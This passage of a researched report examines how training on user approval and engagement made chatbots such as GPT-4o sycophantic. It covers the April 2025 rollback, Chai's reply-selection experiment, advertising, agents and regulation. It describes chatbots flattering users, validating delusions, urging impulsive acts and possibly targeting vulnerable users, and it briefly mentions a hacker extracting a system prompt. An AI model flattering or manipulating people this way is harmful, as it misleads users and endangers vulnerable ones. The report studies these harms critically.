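The preference for agreement appears weaker and less uniform in other data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices between replies. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in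 five countries. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it.

When users made unjustified claims about morality or relationships, the gap rose to 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena but was −2.3 points in Community Alignment. This shows that a developer's choice of raters and rating task can determine whether the training data reward sycophancy. It does not prove that people are more biased when they judge replies to their own messages, because the websites' users and questions differ in many ways.

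The preference for agreement was also stronger when the user's message suggested that they did not want to hear disagreement. Targeting requires natural cues like this one, and training on such choices could teach a model to correct people who seem open to it and agree with those who don't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model, but the finished models they tested already behaved this way.

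Public discussions confirm that users react differently to sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 9.5% of the online discussions it examined expressed serious concern about ChatGPT's sycophancy, including its tendency to validate harmful thoughts, while some users welcomed its affirming manner as emotional support. People who post about a chatbot are not typical users, so these discussions are weak evidence of how common each attitude is.

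Training on user ratings may therefore affect mild flattery and serious harm differently. The average user seems to give higher ratings to a chatbot that takes their side in an argument, so training on pooled ratings can teach the model to do this with everyone. Most users would presumably give a bad rating to a chatbot that encouraged a drug relapse, so training would favour that behaviour only if the model could identify the few users who wouldn't rate it badly.

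### Ratings in real conversations

The closest evidence on serious harm comes from conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to examine 1.5 million of these conversations for "disempowerment potential". This means the conversation could lead the user to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the chatbot or act against their own values. For example, the chatbot might confirm that a user is the victim of an elaborate conspiracy, or write every message the user sends to a romantic partner.

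In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on these ratings without correction could therefore reinforce disempowering behaviour. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained in an Anthropic style to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

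The high ratings do not prove that the chatbot manipulated anyone, because people who want to be told what to do may be pleased when it tells them.

Users can also rate a response before they recognise its harm. Some users who sent messages that Claude had drafted regretted it soon afterwards, with comments such as "it wasn't me". If they had given a well-written draft a thumbs-up when they received it, the rating would not have reflected that regret. Most of the users who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated expressed no regret, so even a later rating might have been favourable.

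Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Vulnerable users are not necessarily gameable, but if gameable users were equally rare, a cue would have to be about 300 times as common among them as among others before flattery raised the expected rating in the worked example. Some of the severely vulnerable users might still be easy to recognise, because they described crises, isolation or dependence on the chatbot at length.

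Existing chatbots seem to behave worse with vulnerable people. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated users with conditions such as depression, mania and psychosis, and scored chatbots' replies from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful behaviour). Replies to these users scored significantly worse than replies to simulated users without such a vulnerability, particularly when the vulnerable users glorified or played down their problems or expressed dependence. Training on user ratings could cause this, but so could a general tendency to follow any user's lead, because vulnerable users more often lead the conversation somewhere harmful.

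## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI traced the fault partly to training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its two accounts, together with reporting by The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, are good evidence that training a model on the pooled approval of many users can make it too flattering and agreeable. They contain no evidence that the model had learned to pick out susceptible users.

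### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that complaints started right away. ChatGPT was calling its users geniuses. When one person jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the plan "has potential".

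Flattery was the most visible problem, but OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

By Sunday the company had decided to go back to an earlier version. Late that night it changed the system prompt, because this requires no retraining. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in general use for four or five days.

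### The causes OpenAI gave

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of feedback, improvements to memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

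Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can do this in combination. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering one 0.2 higher. If clicks have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the frank reply leads by

0.3(1 − w) − 0.2w

With w = 0.4, the lead is 0.10, so training still favours frankness. Now suppose that some other change narrows the primary signal's preference for frankness from 0.3 to 0.1. Without the clicks, frankness again leads by 0.10. With both changes, the lead is

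0.1 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.4 = −0.02

and training favours flattery. Even a small negative figure matters, because reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores higher.

The other accounts attribute more of the fault to user feedback. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post published just after the rollback, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating the fault found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the update's changes one at a time, nor said what its primary signal measures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fault came from the new signal.

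Memory seems to have played a smaller part. OpenAI found that it made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' experiments, in which memory profiles made some models much more agreeable but had no significant effect on others. OpenAI had also begun summarising users' past chats in the background that month, so the model was receiving more personal information about some people than before.

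The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the change. The earlier version included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and preferences and to "match the user's vibe". A model can misreport its own instructions, but Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

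An instruction to mirror each user is a form of personalisation, even without stored information about the person. It would also make flattery vary with what people wrote, even if training had taught the model nothing about different kinds of user. However, OpenAI described the new prompt as a quick way to reduce the harm and still replaced the whole model the next day, which suggests that the earlier prompt was not the main cause.

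### "Local user preference optimization"

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences since before its release in May 2024. The main source is the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). People involved in the training told the Journal that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

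Despite the word "local", the Journal describes a process that pooled users' choices. One person who worked on the model said that OpenAI trained a language model to reproduce the choices users made in these comparisons, then used that second model in training to maximise the score. Nothing in the article suggests that the company fitted a separate score to each user.

Such training can pick up even a weak general taste for flattery, partly because it uses so much data. In a million independent comparisons between a flattering answer and an equally good frank one, chance would shift the flattering answer's share by about 0.05 percentage points either way. A true preference of 50.2% to 49.8% would therefore be clear within a day.

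Real pairs of answers differ in many ways, so OpenAI's comparisons also rewarded qualities such as clarity and warmth. But the model did not have to become more capable to gain approval. Schechner and colleagues report that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals were barely better on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. They still did far better than expected when OpenAI placed an anonymous version on LM Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on that site tend to prefer the more agreeable answer.

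This success encouraged engineers to keep using the signals in later updates, although some employees had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. The training also appears to have increased engagement. A person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the rise in daily active users was a "wow" bump, but this is one person's description of internal figures, and ChatGPT was growing quickly for other reasons. The apparent increase contrasts with Meta's experiment, in which training for hearts also taught the chatbot to say goodbye more often. Users can choose between two answers at any point in a conversation, so these choices may be less biased towards endings than hearts are.

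The Journal's account makes the April signal look less like a departure, because OpenAI was adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to a model it had already trained for approval in another way.

### Why testing did not stop the release

Before releasing an update, OpenAI put it through several kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
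| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that blocked the release |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

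None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring users and emotional reliance, but had not made this research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The A/B test could not fill this gap, because it measured much the same thing that training had maximised. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on their clicks will become more flattering and then do well in a test that counts clicks. To reveal this kind of fault, a check must use another standard, such as whether the praise was deserved.

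Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the decision in more detail. Engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it every day. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users, but OpenAI released it anyway.

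The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a channel on Slack, the workplace messaging service, to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's staff had identified the fault, but the company had no rule for acting on it. The software developer Simon Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers.

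OpenAI's process rewarded engagement as well as approval, because the rate at which users came back each day had become an important measure at the company by April 2025. Choosing the version that people use most works like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' simulations, where selection among learners encouraged behaviour that each learner's own reward did not. One such choice has a limited effect. If five versions differ at random in how often people return to them, the best will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. But a company can accumulate these gains by choosing this way at every update.

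OpenAI's proposed remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, but it would not remove the incentive to flatter those who keep enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues found that a warm, relationship-seeking chatbot lost much of its extra appeal within a month. However, HH also did well on daily return, and Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to go back to a chatbot that had taken their side.

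The company also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let some volunteers try updates early, and to block a launch over faults in a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. The last promise most directly addresses what went wrong with HH. OpenAI later told the Journal that it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not become too powerful, but it did not stop using such data. When it launched GPT-5, OpenAI said that the software that assigns each question to a faster or slower model learns partly from how often users prefer the responses.

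### The version that came back

The rollback restored a version of the chatbot that was still sycophantic. This version, known as GG, dated from late March, and OpenAI described it as more balanced. But Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than older versions.

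GG's flattery caused much less public protest than HH's. People may notice a sudden change more easily than a steady level of flattery, and those who had used GG for a month already had a sense of what was normal. If so, public complaints are a poor guide to how sycophantic a model is. A company that made its chatbot slightly more flattering with each update might never provoke the kind of reaction that forced OpenAI to withdraw HH.

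Reports of serious harm also extend well beyond the few days HH was in use. In March, Altman and other executives began to receive strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT during 2025; nine of them went to hospital and three died. We cannot tell from cases gathered by journalists how often such crises happened or whether the people would have become ill anyway. But the timing makes it unlikely that HH alone was responsible for most of these crises.

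### Flattery for everyone or for a few

The evidence fits the view that one model can flatter everyone. The company pooled training data from all users and released a single model, and complaints arose from ordinary conversations. The user who asked about the cereal cafe was joking and presumably wanted the chatbot to recognise a bad idea. A model that had learned to flatter only people who reward flattery would have been unlikely to praise the idea.

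This does not rule out some targeting. HH could have flattered most people a little and certain people a lot, as a model trained on pooled ratings can in principle do. Testing for this would have meant giving HH the same questions along with messages or notes from different kinds of user, then comparing the replies. OpenAI has not reported such a test. It said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but not which users were affected. The targeting in Williams and colleagues' simulations therefore has not been confirmed in a commercial product.

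HH's flattery came to light because so many people encountered it. They could post examples from their own conversations and find that others had seen the same thing. A model that misbehaved only with a small group would draw few complaints, and some of that group might like the behaviour.

An A/B test would be unlikely to reveal it either. In the earlier worked example, flattering only the 2% of users who reward it raised the average rating from 0.600 to 0.606. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company would need about 105,000 independent ratings for each version. Even then, the result would look like a small improvement. HH's flattery also produced good test results, on a larger scale, but it was obvious to the people who tried HH.

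Finding harm that affects a small group of users requires deliberately looking for it. Before the episode, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress.

### OpenAI's figures on distress

The company published its first estimates of such signs six months later, in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

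| Possible sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Among 800 million weekly users, these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. They come from the period after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, so they do not measure the effects of HH or GG. They also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms, because in a population that large, many people will be unwell in any week whatever software they use.

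The estimates are also sensitive to errors in detection, as OpenAI acknowledges. If q is the true share of affected users, s the share of them that the system detects and f the share of other users that it flags by mistake, it will flag

sq + f(1 − q)

of all users. Suppose it detects 80% of affected users. If it never flags anyone by mistake, a figure of 0.07% means that about 0.09% are really affected. If it wrongly flags just one unaffected user in 2,000, the true share is only about 0.025%. OpenAI has not published these error rates, so the figures are best treated as rough indications of scale.

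Some mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Both this figure and OpenAI's could be accurate, since this one covers people who might be vulnerable to constant validation and OpenAI's covers those who show signs of a crisis in a particular week.

There is better evidence that the model's behaviour can change. OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge replies to difficult conversations, without relying on users' ratings. The clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o when the user showed signs of severe mental illness, and 42% fewer when the user seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI had also chosen the conversations because they were hard,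 so the percentages do not apply to ordinary use.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users disliked the less agreeable replacement, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days because of protests. Schechner and colleagues quote one user who wrote that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend".

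OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then, newer models had settings for warmth and enthusiasm, added partly in response to people who missed GPT-4o's style. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and software developers kept access through a separate service.

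Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% might be 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The Times had put daily use in the hundreds of millions, which would make the number several times larger. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because most ChatGPT users don't pay and no longer had the option.

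Some of the remaining users tried to recreate GPT-4o through the API. These users may have stayed because the same warm manner that annoyed many people in April 2025 suited them unusually well, so their attachment does not show that the model responded to them differently from anyone else.

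## What companies optimise chatbots for

A chatbot is most like a short-video feed when the company selects the chatbot's replies by how likely they are to keep the user coming back. The companion app Chai did this in 2023 and published the results. OpenAI says it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, but it tracks how often people return and has set a target for daily use. Advertising and shopping agents now give companies more reasons to predict what each person will do, and the law only partly restricts this.

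### The Chai experiment

Chai's users talk to artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company tried to lengthen these conversations and bring users back.

The chatbot ran on GPT-J, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary dialogue made it bland. They then trained a second, smaller model to predict engagement. They needed no paid raters because they could label each reply by what the user did next. In one version, a reply counted as good if the user kept talking. In another, it counted as good if the user did not press the button for a different reply, and a third version required both.

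Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the software sent

y* = the draft y with the highest R(x, y)

where x is the recent conversation and R is the predicted chance of a good outcome. This is the feed's rule with drafts in place of clips.

But this was a weaker version of the rule. All users shared the same R, which read only the last part of the current conversation and had no long record of each user. The system also had few drafts to choose from. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four drafts averages 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a thousand clips averages 3.2. Drafting sixteen replies instead of four made conversations 13.6% longer, but the company kept to four because of the cost and delay.

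The main test ran for thirty days and compared new users whose chatbot used one of the three predictors with new users whose chatbot used none. Retention here is the share of people still using the chatbot on the thirtieth day.

| What the predictor looked for | Conversation length | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
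| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In separate tests with other settings and more data, conversations grew by up to 70%. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, so a company with more users could expect a larger gain.

The retention figures are relative. If 10 in 100 new users would have stayed for a month anyway, a 30.3% increase means that 13 did. Each figure also has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Even so, the second predictor seems to have raised retention more than the first while barely lengthening conversations, which suggests that long sessions and return visits are different targets. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar split with Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot: the tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions. That was only a correlation, whereas Chai assigned its users to groups.

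Chai's results do not show that the chatbot exploited anyone. GPT-J was a weak model by today's standards, and a filter that removed its worst replies would make people stay longer simply because the remaining replies were better. The tests with star ratings fit this explanation. A predictor trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that aimed for the full four stars had no clear effect. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the people who stayed were happier, lonelier or sorry about the time they had spent, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot became a better product or a more compulsive one.

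### OpenAI's stated and reported goals

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly because, it says, people come back to something useful.

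TikTok's leaked document listed both time spent and retention as goals. OpenAI rejects time spent as a goal but keeps a version of retention. Its reasoning is sound for someone who returns with a new tax question each week, but less sound for someone who returns every night for reassurance, and a count of return visits does not distinguish between them.

Two months later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he messaged staff that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

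A 5% rise in daily users does not require dramatic changes in anyone's habits. If the average weekly user opens ChatGPT on three days out of seven, and the number of weekly users stays the same, the rise would bring that average to 3.15 days, or one extra day every six or seven weeks. The whole increase could also come from new users. The goal gives teams a reason to prefer whichever version people open more often, but it does not show that OpenAI meant to make existing users more dependent.

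In December, Sam Altman, the chief executive, followed with a "code red". According to a report in Newsday, he asked in a memo for better speed, reliability and personalisation. He also delayed other work, such as agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Schechner and colleagues report in the Wall Street Journal that he also wanted "better use of user signals". That suggests more of the pooled training used for GPT-4o, rather than optimisation for each user.

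The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* makes the most direct claim about training. Citing The Information, it reports that growth targets had begun to influence OpenAI's researchers and that engagement measures were taking precedence in post-training. The article connects this with ChatGPT's tendency to end replies with several follow-up suggestions. Engagement training could explain that tendency, but people may also rate such replies as more helpful. The claim about post-training is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources.

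Most of this reporting is compatible with OpenAI's public position. A company can truthfully say that it does not maximise the time people spend in its app, even if it works hard to get them to open it on more days.

### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, describes how the model should behave and contrasts Claude with media built to capture attention. Under the constitution, Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while someone who relies on Claude for emotional support should get that support along with encouragement to find it elsewhere too.

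OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells its models to avoid sycophancy. Since October 2025 it has also told them to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper, by contrast, puts engagement first.

The Anthropic and OpenAI documents set standards for replies, but a company can still choose between two models that meet them based on which one brings people back more often. Choosing this way favours traits that the standards allow and that bring people back, such as a slightly warmer tone or one more follow-up question.

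### Subscriptions, business customers and advertising

How a company earns money affects how much it gains from extra use. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent. The company keeps $17 if the subscriber sends 300 messages and $14 if they send 600. It wants the subscriber to renew, so it has a reason to make the chatbot useful or habit-forming, but it loses money on every additional message.

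If a free user's messages also cost one cent each and each earns two cents from advertising, the company makes a profit of $3 from 300 messages and $6 from 600. It therefore gains from longer conversations, much as a company running a video feed gains from longer viewing.

Business customers further weaken the link between engagement and income, because the employer pays and mainly wants work done. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes the company's subscription and enterprise businesses as already strong and advertising as one of several sources of income. It also promises that ads will not influence answers and that advertisers will not see conversations, and it states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

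Altman had once been much warier of advertising in chatbots. In 2024, according to The Decoder, he called it dystopian to imagine a chatbot telling people what to buy, and in June 2025 he said that letting payments affect ChatGPT's output would be "a trust-destroying moment". OpenAI began showing ads in the United States in February 2026, on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by October, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

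The system that selects these ads is a recommender. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, it weighs the current conversation, the content of the ad and, if the user has personalisation switched on, signals from the rest of their ChatGPT use. An auction then chooses among the eligible ads, taking into account both relevance and bids. OpenAI does not give the formula, but a simple version, in which the bid is multiplied by the chance of a click, shows why information about the user is valuable. A bid of $4 per click with a 1% chance of a click is worth an expected 4 cents, while a bid of $3 with a 2% chance is worth 6 cents. The company therefore earns more if it can predict which ad a particular person will click.

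Advertisers also supply data. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, bought two ads and found that an advertiser can upload email addresses or phone numbers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts. A list must have more than 25,000 entries before it can be used for targeting, so an advertiser can't aim an ad at one named person but could aim it at a large group of people known to have debt problems. Buchodi (2026), in *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, reports that companies that advertise on ChatGPT also put OpenAI's code on their own websites. The code can link what someone reads, searches for or buys there to that person's ChatGPT account. Buchodi reproduced this on a phone and observed 936 advertisers' versions of the code.

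OpenAI already lets advertisers optimise their campaigns for purchases on their websites. Those purchases give the company the measure of persuasion that an automatic loop needs. The loop chooses between finished ads that are separate from the chatbot's answer, so it resembles targeted advertising elsewhere more than a chatbot that adapts its arguments. But in January OpenAI said that people might soon be able to ask questions about an ad before deciding whether to buy. No experiment on persuasive chatbots has yet tested a system that both writes replies to such questions and learns from the resulting sales.

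Ruth, the night-shift nurse, would probably see no ad when she asks whether bad sleep causes dementia, because OpenAI excludes ads from conversations about health and other sensitive topics. That rule covers only where ads appear, so it may not rule out a mattress ad in a later conversation about furnishing her bedroom. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* lists past chats among the things it matches ads to. Ruth could turn personalisation off, or refuse ads altogether and get fewer free messages a day.

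Battelle (2026) argues in *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* that the separation between ads and answers will not last. OpenAI started to sell ads by the click in April 2026, which lets advertisers compare its results with those of Google and Meta. If OpenAI's ads do worse, Battelle expects the company to change its products until the ads perform better. He bases this prediction on the history of other companies, and nobody has shown that ads have altered ChatGPT's answers. Even if ads never alter answers, OpenAI could raise advertising income by favouring models that people talk to for longer.

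### Agents that act through users' accounts

Personal agents carry out tasks through a user's accounts, such as sending an email or paying for a flight. Meta launched one called Muse in September 2026. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of the people who took it up use it daily, mostly for shopping, and that the average purchase is over $200. Muse is free unless a user wants more capacity or a better model. Meta plans to charge the seller when Muse helps complete a sale.

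A commission rewards sales rather than attention. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more per American user than the "several hundreds of dollars annually" the company earns from its other apps. If the fee were 3%, a figure chosen only for illustration, Meta would earn $6 on a $200 purchase. To make $300 a year from one user, it would need fifty such purchases, or $10,000 of spending. Meta could reach that total by handling purchases people would have made anyway, but it could also gain by encouraging extra purchases or steering people towards sellers who pay the fee.

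An agent would also be in a good position to learn what persuades a particular user. Time reviewed internal instructions under which Muse keeps continuously updated files on its users and the people they know, including people who do not use it (*Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, 2026). Fried's *Meta's new motto* (2026), meanwhile, describes how Meta presents privacy as central to the product. Each time a user accepts or declines a purchase that an agent proposes, the choice creates a record much like the one created when a viewer finishes or skips a short video. Meta has not said that it uses such records to change how Muse proposes purchases.

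OpenAI's agents, called Dots, earn income from subscriptions instead. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that the company has extended them to a cheaper subscription, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists only paid plans. Its examples include an agent that notices a higher internet bill and looks for a better deal, which saves the user money and earns OpenAI no commission. Dots are also meant to find ways to help before the user asks. Unlike a chatbot that only answers, an agent that starts conversations can bring users back, as a video app's notifications do.

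### What the law would catch

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and those that exploit vulnerabilities stemming from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both bans apply only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The inclusion of effects matters because training can produce a tactic that no employee chose.

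The first ban could well apply to the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation that encouraged a pharmacist to steal medication, if a company released it. The second could well apply to a chatbot that steered people in financial trouble into ruinous loans. Most of the behaviour that worries researchers is milder. Flattering someone into feeling slightly surer that they are right in a quarrel is unlikely to count as significant harm, and neither is persuading them to buy a magnesium supplement they don't need. The list of vulnerabilities also leaves out people who are merely gullible, lonely or fond of praise. Neither ban forbids companies to optimise for each user's engagement as such.

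European data protection law restricts the data that can be used to target ads. *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's EU privacy policy distinguishes personalised ads from generic ones. Personalised ads can draw on past chats and require the user's consent. Generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and device type, and OpenAI relies on its legitimate interests for these instead of asking for consent. Someone who refuses personalisation therefore avoids ads based on past chats but may still see an ad that matches what they have just typed.

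The EU has acted most directly against feeds under its Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their design. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke this law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. Such a case does not require proof that the company manipulated any particular person, so it can cover ordinary engagement optimisation, which the AI Act's bans cannot. However, that finding is not final, and the Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot's web search may count as a search engine, but a private conversation that the chatbot does not publish fits neither category well.

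New York and California have laws specifically for companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, and requires operators to remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours. An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps to avoid unpredictable rewards and encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. Chai's method of choosing replies would therefore be legal under either law if the app gave the required reminders and handled crises properly.

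Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and effective from January 2027, comes closer to regulating the goal. It prohibits manipulative engagement techniques with minors, including excessive praise meant to prolong use and appeals to guilt when a child tries to leave. This would cover a companion chatbot that had learned to flatter teenagers into staying, whether it flattered all of them or only the most receptive, but it would not protect adults from the same techniques.
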